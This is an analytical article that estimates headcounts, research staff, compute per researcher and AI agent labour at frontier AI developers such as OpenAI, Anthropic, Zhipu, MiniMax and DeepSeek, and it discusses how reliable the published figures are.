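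- There are 558 job postings in 2025, more than one for every employee. That would be bizarre for a company of 464 people whose staff had grown by 14% in a year. It is reasonable for the whole of OpenAI, which had roughly 700 openings in March 2026, so the postings may have been matched to the right company and the employees to the wrong one.

Some of the percentages also don't match the totals. Revelio Labs calls the change from 182 postings to 558 a 101.6% increase, although the number more than tripled. The percentages may compare different dates from the totals, but a reader can't tell.

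The count might be right for OpenAI OpCo if that entity, like the UK subsidiary, employs only part of the group's staff. But this wouldn't explain the low salaries, and the count would still be wrong for most readers, who want to know how many people work at OpenAI.

A standard discount won't correct such estimates. Those for Anthropic were mostly too high, but cutting the OpenAI figure of 464 by a fifth would make it less accurate.

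### Plans are not counts

The Financial Times report of March 2026 also said that OpenAI aimed to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. That is a target, so a table of staff numbers shouldn't list it beside Anthropic's 5,300. To reach 8,000, OpenAI would have had to add a net 3,500 people in about nine months, or nearly 400 a month.

Earlier in 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would slow its hiring, which is hard to reconcile with the target. Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 in nine months is a rate of more than doubling in a year, and Heninger estimates that OpenAI was already doubling each year. Perhaps the plan changed between the two reports, or perhaps Altman meant that hiring would be slower than under some even faster plan.

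Anthropic's history suggests that a company can say it is slowing its hiring and still add more people than before. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring by November 2024, after adding about 650 people in less than a year. In the first nine months of 2025 it added about 1,000. Its growth rate did fall, from more than threefold a year to 2.7-fold, so it could fairly say that it had slowed down.

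Office space is another kind of plan that people can mistake for staff. Ingham reports that OpenAI leased a London office with room for 544 people in April 2026, when it had roughly 200 in the city. The lease is good evidence that OpenAI intended to grow there, since it costs money, but the office's capacity doesn't show how many people work there.

The latest known count for OpenAI is 4,500, from March 2026. Anthropic had 5,300 people on 30 September, and it is unclear which company was larger on that date. If OpenAI was hiring at a steady pace and on course for its target, it would have had about 6,900 people by then. It needed to add only about 800 in six months to stay ahead, so it was probably larger, but this is a guess about its hiring.

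### Reasons to look large or small

A company may want to look large because investors can take a growing staff as a sign that the business is doing well, and recruits may prefer a company that others are joining. Governments also welcome news of jobs, which gives a company a reason to announce ambitious plans for an office before filling it.

AI companies have an unusually strong reason to report few employees, because they sell a product that is supposed to let fewer people do more work. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Anthropic's amended filing compared headcount that had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024 with quarterly revenue that was 86 times higher, and gave Claude part of the credit. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* likewise describes Anthropic as pitching itself as a highly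 productive organisation. Amodei was saying "Talent density beats talent mass" as early as 2024.

When Olson published estimates of how many people worked on AI safety, Anthropic objected that the figure for its own team was too low. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a small total staff and a large safety team, and it could report both by defining "staff" narrowly and "safety" broadly.

Companies can understate their staff without lying by leaving out contractors, picking a date before a large group of new employees starts, or quoting a yearly average while the staff is growing. But a motive to do this isn't proof that they did. Amodei had a reason to understate Anthropic's size in 2024, but the number he gave was slightly higher than the one in the prospectus. Anthropic also could have reported higher revenue per employee. It divided a year's revenue by the 5,300 people it had at the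 end of the year. Using the average for the year, about 3,600, would have raised the result from $6.6 million to well over $9 million.

Leaks are harder to judge because the reader doesn't know who the source is. An employee, an investor and a rival would each have different reasons to exaggerate. A good reporter knows the source and can allow for those reasons, which is one reason to prefer a leak in an established newspaper to an unsigned number on a website.

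### A checklist for any published figure

- Trace the number to whoever gave it first. Ten websites that copy one estimate are still one source.
- Find the date the count applies to, which may be months before publication. For a company growing like Anthropic, each month of delay makes a figure about 8% too low.
- Check which legal entity the number covers and whether it includes contractors.
- Make sure it is a count on one date and not a yearly average, a hiring target or the capacity of an office.
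- Compare it with something else that depends on staff, such as the wage bill or an earlier count.
- Calculate growth only from figures that come from the same source and follow the same rule.
- Ask whether whoever supplied the number would benefit from a higher or a lower one.
- If the only figure is an estimate from online profiles, treat it as a rough guess. For Anthropic, one such guess was three times too high.

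## A worked comparison of company staff and model teams

Of nine prominent AGI developers, only six have a staff count worth including in a table, and the oldest of those counts dates from early 2025. Some of the nine are less well known than OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division into which Meta moved its AI work in 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek, also Chinese, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

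The grades are the ratings that Epoch AI uses. A blank row means that no reliable count is available.

| Developer | Employees | Date | Source | What the figure includes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Prospectus, as reported by IBTimes UK | The whole company | Confident |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | Financial Times | Apparently the whole company | Likely |
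| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Press report | One division, with its product and infrastructure staff | Likely |
| Zhipu | 883 | 30 June 2025 | Prospectus | All full-time employees | Confident |
| MiniMax | 385 | 30 September 2025 | Prospectus | All full-time employees | Confident |
| Safe Superintelligence | about 20 | Early 2025 | Press reports | The whole company | Likely |
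| Google DeepMind | | | | | |
| SpaceX's AI unit | | | | | |
| DeepSeek | | | | | |

The grades don't reflect how old a count is. Zhipu's count is as official as Anthropic's but fifteen months older. Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed companies and must publish annual reports, and counts from those reports should replace the prospectus figures.

OpenAI's number is less well supported than its wide circulation suggests. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* says the Financial Times got it from two people familiar with the company's plans. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* carries the version by Reuters, which could not immediately verify the Financial Times report or get a reply from OpenAI.

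A prospectus would settle the matter, but OpenAI's is still confidential. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) dates the filing to 8 June 2026, one week after Anthropic filed confidentially.

### The three blank rows

SpaceX's prospectus gives only one staff total for the whole company, and the AI unit's revenue is a poor basis for estimating its share of that staff. Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026) gives xAI's revenue for 2025 as $3.2 billion and X's advertising sales as $1.8 billion. More than half of the unit's revenue therefore came from advertising on a social network, which doesn't indicate how many people work on Grok. The unit also lost $6.4 billion that year, so its spending on AI bore little relation to what it earned.

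Even an official headcount for the unit would be hard to compare with those of other labs. According to its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), SpaceX owns and runs the data centres where it trains its models. It also plans to start making chips with Tesla and Intel. Other developers leave much of this work to suppliers.

Google DeepMind's headcount is better left blank than estimated by subtraction. The Glass.ai estimate that Olson published in 2026 put OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at a little over 11,000 employees combined. Subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 and Anthropic's staff leaves anywhere from 1,200 to 4,000, depending on the month of the estimate, because Anthropic grew from about 2,500 people to 5,300 between January and September. That remainder also includes any errors in the other figures, and it would still have to be split between Google DeepMind and xAI.

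DeepSeek doesn't publish a headcount, but its model reports list their contributors. The DeepSeek-V3 report, from December 2024, lists about 200 people. This comparison uses that number as a rough estimate of DeepSeek's total staff, though it may leave out employees who didn't work on the model and includes some who had already left.

### From total staff to research staff

Zhipu and MiniMax are the only developers in the table with a published figure for anything close to research staff. Zhipu's prospectus counts 657 of its 883 employees, or about 74%, as research and development staff. MiniMax's share is also about 74%, or roughly 285 people. Companies tend to define research and development broadly, so these numbers may include engineers who build apps rather than models. If between 60% and 100% of the research and development staff develop or train models, Zhipu has 390 to 660 research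 staff and MiniMax has 170 to 285.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes such a split. The best available clue is the mix of jobs they advertise, which, as the example of the lab with 1,000 employees showed, can be very different from the mix of people already there. It is safer to apply the advertised mix only to recent hires and to make a separate assumption about everyone else. The estimate for Anthropic works like this:

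1. Anthropic had about 1,960 employees at the end of September 2025. Assume that 30% to 60% of them were research staff, which gives 590 to 1,180 people.
2. It added about 3,340 more over the next year. In March 2026, 12% of its open roles were in research, so take 12% as the low assumption for these new employees. That gives 400 people.
3. For the high assumption, take 40%, or 1,340 people. Denain and Hutcheson's "research" category may leave out many engineers who do help to train models, and one advertisement can lead to several hires.
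4. Adding the two groups gives a low estimate of about 1,000 research staff and a high one of about 2,500. That is between 19% and 47% of the company.

The estimate for OpenAI needs two further assumptions, because the company's last count is from March 2026 and there is no checked figure for the year before. Heninger's estimate that its staff was doubling every year implies about 2,250 people in March 2025 and as many new ones since. If 30% to 60% of the older group and 7% to 40% of the newer group worked in research, OpenAI had between 830 and 2,250 research staff in March 2026.

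By the end of September the company might have had from 4,500 employees, if it had stopped growing, to 6,900, if it was on course for its target of 8,000. According to The Decoder, most of the planned hires would go into product development, engineering, research and sales, which is too vague to narrow the range. If 40% of the additional 2,400 people worked in research, the high estimate of research staff would rise to about 3,200, while the low estimate would stay near 800.

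The remaining developers are quicker to work out but the results are no more certain:

| Developer | Research staff | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 800 to 3,200 | 30–60% of older staff, 7–40% of newer staff, between no growth and full growth since March |
| Anthropic | 1,000 to 2,500 | 30–60% of older staff, 12–40% of newer staff |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 900 to 1,800 | 30–60% of the division, and no change in size since October 2025 |
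| Zhipu | 390 to 660 | 60–100% of its research and development staff |
| MiniMax | 170 to 285 | 60–100% of its research and development staff |
| DeepSeek | 100 to 300 | About 150 in late 2024, and since then anything from a one-third cut to a doubling |
| Safe Superintelligence | 15 to 60 | Between 75% of the early 2025 staff and three times that staff, all of them researchers |

The figure of 150 for DeepSeek comes from the V3 report, which divides its contributors into groups. About three quarters are listed under research and engineering.

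The percentages for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are guesses, written down so that readers can replace them. Someone who knows those companies well might choose 50% to 70% for the older staff, which would raise every result. Anthropic's total headcount is accurate to within about 1%, but the top of the range for its research staff is two and a half times the bottom. Better headcounts would hardly help, because nearly all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what the employees do.

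The conversion can also shrink the apparent gap between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic has six times as many employees as Zhipu. Its research staff might also be six times as large, but it might be only one and a half times as large because so much of its recent hiring has been in sales.

### How the order changes

Comparing the developers in pairs makes it easier to see which differences hold up. The last column shows how many more outside workers, in full-time equivalents, the smaller developer would need to use than the larger one for their totals to be equal.

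| Pair | More employees | More research staff | Outside workers needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on which is larger |
| Anthropic and Meta Superintelligence Labs | Anthropic, probably | Unclear | 2,300 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs and Zhipu | Meta | Meta, probably | 2,100 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Zhipu | Zhipu, probably | 500 |
| MiniMax and DeepSeek | MiniMax, probably | Unclear | 185 |
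| DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, probably | 180 |

The ranking of the lower half by total staff would hold even if these companies had grown considerably since the last counts. MiniMax would have had to more than double its workforce to reach Zhipu's 883, and Zhipu would have had to grow sixfold to reach Anthropic's 5,300. Meta's division is less certain to be third. It would have passed Anthropic's count if it had grown by a little over three quarters since October 2025, and Anthropic itself grew faster than that.

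The ranges for research staff at the three largest American developers overlap almost completely, so any of the three could have the most researchers. DeepSeek and MiniMax can no longer be ranked either. But the developers still fall into clear groups, with roughly a thousand or more research staff at the top, a few hundred at the Chinese companies and a few dozen at Safe Superintelligence.

Including contractors could change the order again, but nobody outside these companies can say how, because none of the developers in the table publishes how many labellers work on its models through other firms. The last column shows how many it would take. To close the gap of 2,300 with Anthropic, Meta would need about 9,200 people labelling data for ten hours a week, if Anthropic used none. That number is plausible, because in 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which provides labelled data through a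 large network of contractors who aren't on Meta's payroll. At the other end of the table, 740 people working ten hours a week would bring DeepSeek level with MiniMax.

SpaceX's AI unit could look much larger or smaller depending on whether the count covers all employees or only research staff. About 1,000 AI tutors still worked there after the layoffs of September 2025. A research count would exclude these tutors, who alone outnumber Zhipu's entire staff.

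### Counting the people named on a model

A company's staff may be divided among several models, sales and many side projects. The names in the report released with a model are a better guide to how many people built it.

| Model | Report published | People named | How the list works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 31 | Ordinary list of authors |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 280 | Grouped by area of work, from training to deployment |
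| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | about 560 | Everyone who was on the project for at least a fifth of its duration |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 200 | Research and engineering, data annotation, business and compliance |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 200 | 18 core contributors, then everyone else |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | July 2025 | more than 3,000 | One very long list |

The table lists a hundred times as many people for Gemini 2.5 as for GPT-3. Much of that growth comes from a change in who gets credit, but some of it is real, since Gemini 2.5 handles images, sound and video and serves a vast number of users, while GPT-3 was a text model that began as a research project.

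OpenAI's author lists show the change. The company had somewhat more than 100 employees when GPT-3 came out, so the paper's 31 authors were less than a third of its staff. Pasricha gives OpenAI 375 employees in February 2023, a month before GPT-4. The GPT-4 report has roughly 280 names, equal to about three quarters of the company. If the GPT-3 paper had listed as many names relative to staff, it would have had at least 75, and the number of names would have grown less than fourfold between the two models instead of ninefold.

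#### What makes a list longer

The GPT-4 report credits people for legal, communications and finance work as well as for training the model. They were part of the effort, but the GPT-3 paper names mostly researchers and engineers, so comparing the two lists treats different groups as if they were the same.

People can also be listed for brief help. Meta's report on Llama 3 is unusual in stating a rule. Contributors were on the project for at least a fifth of its duration, and core contributors for at least two thirds. If all 560 people had done only the minimum, the list would be equivalent to 112 people working from start to finish. The true figure must be higher, because many are core contributors, but it could be well below 560. Even 112 assumes that people worked full-time on Llama while they were assigned to it, which the rule doesn't require.

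Gemini 2.5 is an extreme case. Google signed the report as the "Gemini Team" and named people from across the company, so the list is closer to a staff directory than to a list of authors. The order of the names doesn't show who did most of the work either, because the initials of the first names at the top of the list spell a message that begins "Gemini models can think".

A company has little to lose from a long list, and leaving someone out may cause resentment. Most of these reports don't go through a journal, so no editor insists on a stricter standard. Lists would therefore probably grow over time even if teams stayed the same size.

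Contributor lists also include people who have left, so turnover makes the lists longer. DeepSeek marks these people, but few other developers do. If a project replaced a third of its 150-person team halfway through, its list would have 200 names, even though the team never had more than 150 people at once.

#### What makes a list shorter

Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3 lists no individual authors, only the company's name. Competition gives developers a reason to leave names out, since rivals can use a list of contributors to see whom to recruit and roughly how many people are working on what.

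Contributor lists also leave out most people who aren't employees. The GPT-4 report acknowledges the outside experts who tested the model for dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't name the contractors who wrote and rated example answers. The DeepSeek-V3 report names about thirty data annotators, which makes DeepSeek's team look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both reports followed the same rule for whom to list.

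Models also build on earlier work. DeepSeek-V3 uses designs that DeepSeek introduced with V2, so people who worked only on V2 contributed to V3 but may not be listed in its report. The count also leaves out suppliers' staff, such as the Microsoft engineers who built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, just as most astronomy papers don't list the people who built the telescope.

Some developers still list contributors in their model reports. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5 and the report on Kimi K2, by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, both came out in mid-2025, and each names well over 100 people. The GLM-4.5 list covers only a minority of the 657 research and development staff that Zhipu's prospectus gives for almost the same date. In 2023 a model report could credit three quarters of OpenAI's staff, but a developer with several products and a stricter rule for authorship credits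 a far smaller share. One company's ratio therefore can't be used to estimate the other's staff.

### The study of DeepSeek's authors

A single list can't show whether the same people keep working together. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, took the names from five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. They looked these people up in OpenAlex, a public database of academic publications, to find where they had studied and worked.

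The five papers had 223 authors between them. Zegart and Johnston found past affiliations for 201, more than half of whom had never studied or worked outside China. Only 31 people, or 14% of all the authors, contributed to all five papers.

The figure of 31 is a better measure of continuity at DeepSeek than of the size of its core team. At least 31 people stayed with the company's main projects for about a year, during which it went from a little-known developer to one whose models alarmed American investors. The people outside this group were not necessarily peripheral. Someone who joined in the spring of 2024 and then led the work on R1 would not be among the 31, because they would have missed the first paper. The figure also can't be larger than the number of authors on the paper with the fewest, however stable the staff.

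The 223, by contrast, may well be higher than DeepSeek's staff on any one day, because it includes everyone who appeared on any of the papers over thirteen months. A person who wrote part of one paper counts as much as someone who worked on all five.

OpenAlex can also confuse people who share a name, a common problem when it has Chinese names only in Latin letters. DeepSeek's reports list some contributors by initials and surname. Such mix-ups affect the findings about careers more than the number of authors, because a database that confuses two researchers called Wei Zhang could attribute one's American degree to the other.

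Judging whether 31 is unusual would require the same count for other developers, which the study doesn't provide. A rival with 500 authors, 70 of whom appear on every paper, would have the same 14% continuity as DeepSeek but a core more than twice as large. A fair comparison would need papers that cover the same length of time and use the same rule for authorship, and it could not include developers that no longer name their contributors.

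### Which model teams were really larger

One way to test a difference in length between two lists is to ask how little the people on the longer list would have had to do for the teams to be equal.

Google's team for Gemini 2.5 passes this test easily against DeepSeek's for V3. If all 200 people on DeepSeek's list had worked on V3 full-time from beginning to end, Google's 3,000 would have matched them by giving less than 7% of their time on average, or about one day every three weeks. Some of them probably gave no more than that, but it is hard to believe that the average was so low. So Google used more people, though the true ratio could be far from the lists' fifteen to one.

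The comparison between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 is much closer. Meta's list is almost three times as long, but its minimum of 112 full-time people is below DeepSeek's 200. Meta's team was probably larger, since many of its people stayed for most of the project, but the published lists don't prove it.

The contributor lists for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are closer still in size, with 280 and 200 names. Both include people outside research, such as lawyers and finance staff at OpenAI and annotators and compliance staff at DeepSeek, and neither report gives the length of time anyone worked. Removing the non-research groups from DeepSeek's list leaves about 150 people. If just under half of OpenAI's contributors were in comparable supporting roles or helped only briefly, the two research teams would have been about the same size.

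## Counting computing power and AI agents beside people

Even if the research teams behind GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were the same size, they may not have been able to do the same amount of work. AI researchers test their ideas on computer chips, and a team with ten times as many chips can test far more ideas. Developers now also use chips to run AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and do some of the work that employees used to do. A comparison of research effort therefore needs a figure for compute and a way to account for the work agents do.

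### Why a researcher needs chips

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will improve a model without testing it. They usually train one small model with the method and another without it, compare the two, and try again at a larger scale if the result looks good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, lists other steps that can delay the work, such as catching bugs during training, and names compute as a further limit on progress.

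Suppose 100 researchers share 10,000 chips, and each experiment uses 100 chips for a week. The lab can run 100 experiments a week, or one per researcher. If it hires another 100 researchers but buys no chips, it can still run only 100 experiments a week, so each researcher gets one every two weeks. The new people may still help by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them on fewer chips. The next section explains the formula for how far people can make up for missing chips.

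An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers want to run more experiments than they have chips for. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to experiments on other models.

*Compute per researcher* is one measure of how well equipped researchers are. It is the compute used for research and development (R&D) over some period, divided by the average number of research staff over that period. Developers rarely publish either number.

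### Anthropic's compute bill

The Indian Express (2026), citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, a count consistent with its revenue figures, so it spent about $1.7 million per employee over the six months, a rate of $3.4 million a year.

However, the headcount is from September, while the calculation covers January to June. If Anthropic grew steadily, it had about 2,500 employees at the start of January and 4,100 at the end of June, or about 3,250 on average. Using that average raises the result to $5.5 million a year, so the figure based on the September headcount is almost 40% too low.

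Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure cost | Average employees (estimated) | Cost per employee, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | 1,200 | $3.9 million |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 3,250 | $5.5 million |
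| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | 4,700 | $8.5 million |

Anthropic's cost per employee more than doubled in about sixteen months, so headcount alone leaves out much of the growth in what the company puts into its models and products.

But this is still not compute per researcher, because the bill also covers *inference*, the computation that produces Claude's answers to customers. Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so inference must have grown a lot. When customers use Claude more, the cost per employee rises even if no researcher runs another experiment. The bill may also include idle chips, since Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years in advance and pay for most of it even if it goes unused.

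Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, based on a report in The Information, and $2.7 billion on inference, based on Anthropic's reported profit margin. That would put roughly 60% of the compute spending into R&D. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative", but the prospectus supports the total. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, only 8% more than Epoch AI's two figures combined. Epoch AI's estimate for everything else, including staff, was much too low, at $2.9 billion compared with $5.3 billion in the prospectus.

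The 2026 total doesn't separate the two uses. If R&D took between 30% and 60% of it, and Anthropic had between 750 and 1,700 research staff on average in the first half of the year (by the method used for the September estimate), compute per researcher was between $3.2 million and $14 million a year. The crude figure of $5.5 million lies within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

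### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

A cleaner figure requires someone to divide the bill. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's spending in 2024, using press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors:

1. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference.
2. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but its accounts spread such costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which means that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024.
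3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together and got $5 billion for R&D.

On these figures, about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D and the other 26% to serving customers. If the company had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute spending would be $6 billion. The investor documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter. The inference figure also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

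Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research.

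Researchers compete for the compute used in experiments, so the cost of training one famous model is a poor guide to how well equipped a lab's researchers are. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller companies, with final runs taking 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad.

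Separating R&D compute from inference lets us estimate compute per researcher for four developers. The figure of 1,300 for OpenAI's average staff in 2024 is a rough interpolation. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic assume that 30% to 60% of employees were research staff, and the rows for the Chinese companies use the ranges from the previous section.

| Developer and period | R&D compute, as a yearly rate | Research staff | Compute per researcher |
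|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 390 to 780 | $6.4 million to $13 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 480 to 960 | $4.3 million to $8.5 million |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $366 million | 390 to 660 | $0.6 million to $0.9 million |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $189 million | 170 to 285 | $0.7 million to $1.1 million |

The lowest estimate for the American companies is nearly four times the highest for the Chinese ones. Zhipu may have had about as many researchers in mid-2025 as OpenAI had during 2024, but each OpenAI researcher had roughly ten times as much to spend on experiments. Zhipu's figure is somewhat too low because it covers computing services bought from other firms but not its own equipment, though this is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

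#### Counting chips instead of dollars

Two companies can also spend different amounts on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating how many chips each developer uses, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Three of the five developers it covers have a staff count dated close enough to the end of 2025 for a comparison. The ranges below reflect only the uncertainty in the chip estimates.

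| Developer | Chips in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Employees (approx.) | Chips per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 3,900 | 450 (320 to 560) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2,500 | 480 (340 to 690) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3,000 | 330 (200 to 550) |

OpenAI probably had the most chips of the three, but Anthropic may have had slightly more per employee. The ranges overlap so much that any order is possible. These chips also served customers, so the table compares total computing power, not the amount used for research. Computing power can grow much faster than staff. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents for some 770 people, or roughly 130 per person. Two years later, it had about five times as many employees and 17 times as much computing power.

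### Sutskever's case for the small company

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever argued that the gap between his company, Safe Superintelligence, and its large rivals is much smaller if you count only the resources left for research. He said the rivals spend much of their compute on inference, need many engineers and salespeople for their products, and have some of their researchers working on product features. He added that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest possible computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the modern boom in neural networks, ran on two graphics chips.

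Sutskever had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but each step can be tested. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by then. Suppose it spent $1 billion a year on compute, all of it for research. Epoch AI describes the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 as roughly triple the previous year's budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. About $9 billion of the 2025 budget was projected to go to R&D, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI would then have outspent Safe Superintelligence 17 to 1 on total compute, but 9 to 1 on R&D compute. If half of OpenAI's R&D compute went to product features, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1.

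Sutskever is right that removing inference narrows the gap in compute, but the effect is weaker at real companies, and the larger company still spends many times more. At yearly rates, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu on compute in 2025, and about 11 times as much on R&D compute alone. The ratio of Anthropic's spending to MiniMax's falls from 28 to 22 when only R&D compute is counted.

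By published headcounts, OpenAI has about 225 times as many staff as Safe Superintelligence. For research staff alone, the ratio falls to somewhere between 14 and 150 to 1. Safe Superintelligence may have more compute per researcher. If 15 to 60 people shared $1 billion of compute a year, each would have $17 million to $67 million, compared with perhaps $6 million to $13 million for each OpenAI researcher in 2025.

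A company with few researchers and plenty of compute can test one promising idea about as thoroughly as a large rival would. It can't test as many ideas, which is a serious disadvantage if nobody knows in advance which will work. The size of that disadvantage depends on how well the small company chooses what to test. About 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 was used for things other than final runs, and a lab that could reliably predict the results of experiments would save much of that. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some exploration by copying what already works. Safe Superintelligence can do less of this because Sutskever wants to try something different.

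The argument also weakens as the large companies grow. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and, as in 2025, half of that goes to R&D, that year's research compute would cost about eight times the total Safe Superintelligence had raised by the time of the interview.

### AI agents as labour

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its work AI was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents, more than six for every employee, were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic also said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

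To get the 26%, Anthropic rated the work described in internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, a person supervises while AI "can complete most of [a] task end-to-end from a high-level prompt" (Anthropic, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which lets it cover far more than people could read but makes errors in Claude's favour harder to rule out.

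The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster the company moves. If that work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much. Supervision would reduce the gain, while AI's help with the other tasks would increase it.

#### Why an agent isn't an employee

One could try converting agents into full-time equivalents, as with part-time labellers. If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. Adding those full-time equivalents to Anthropic's staff would make it about as large as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

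Hours are a poor unit for agents, though, because an agent can spend hours waiting for a training run to finish, and one that splits its task among five others counts as six. OpenAI found that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every human workday in mid-August. If Anthropic's agents run around the clock, its figure would be about 27. Anthropic probably doesn't get nine times as much help from agents. More likely, the two companies count different activities as an agent at work, or far fewer than 30,000 agents run at night.

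The quality of agents' work varies too. In the six months before OpenAI's report, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including the top two in its overall ranking, on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

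Agents also take over some jobs much more than others. OpenAI's agents wrote a great deal of code, monitored training runs and gave technical help, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. One OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments because agents now solve many of these problems. There is no single exchange rate between agents and people, since an agent may replace most of a support engineer's weekly work but almost none of a research director's.

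Counting agents as staff would also count some resources twice, because the compute bill already includes the chips that run them. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 of agent computation a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. The larger sum is a noticeable share of the compute available to a researcher. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Agents are better reported separately, as agent-hours per employee, with only people included in the staff count.

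This could change if agents became able to work without supervision. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The company's headcount would be almost useless as a measure of effort.

The compute figures are also relevant to whether safety work is understaffed. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in a sample week in July. That is a share of research alone, whereas Olson's estimate of 119 safety staff was between 2% and 5% of all Anthropic employees, depending on the estimate's exact date. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counts work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally.

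### More code is not the same as faster progress

According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Mint, the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of the code contributions in September. Code is not a good measure of research, so the increase doesn't show that each engineer now does the work of 45.

Anthropic's own assessment of its progress was much more modest. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2026, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

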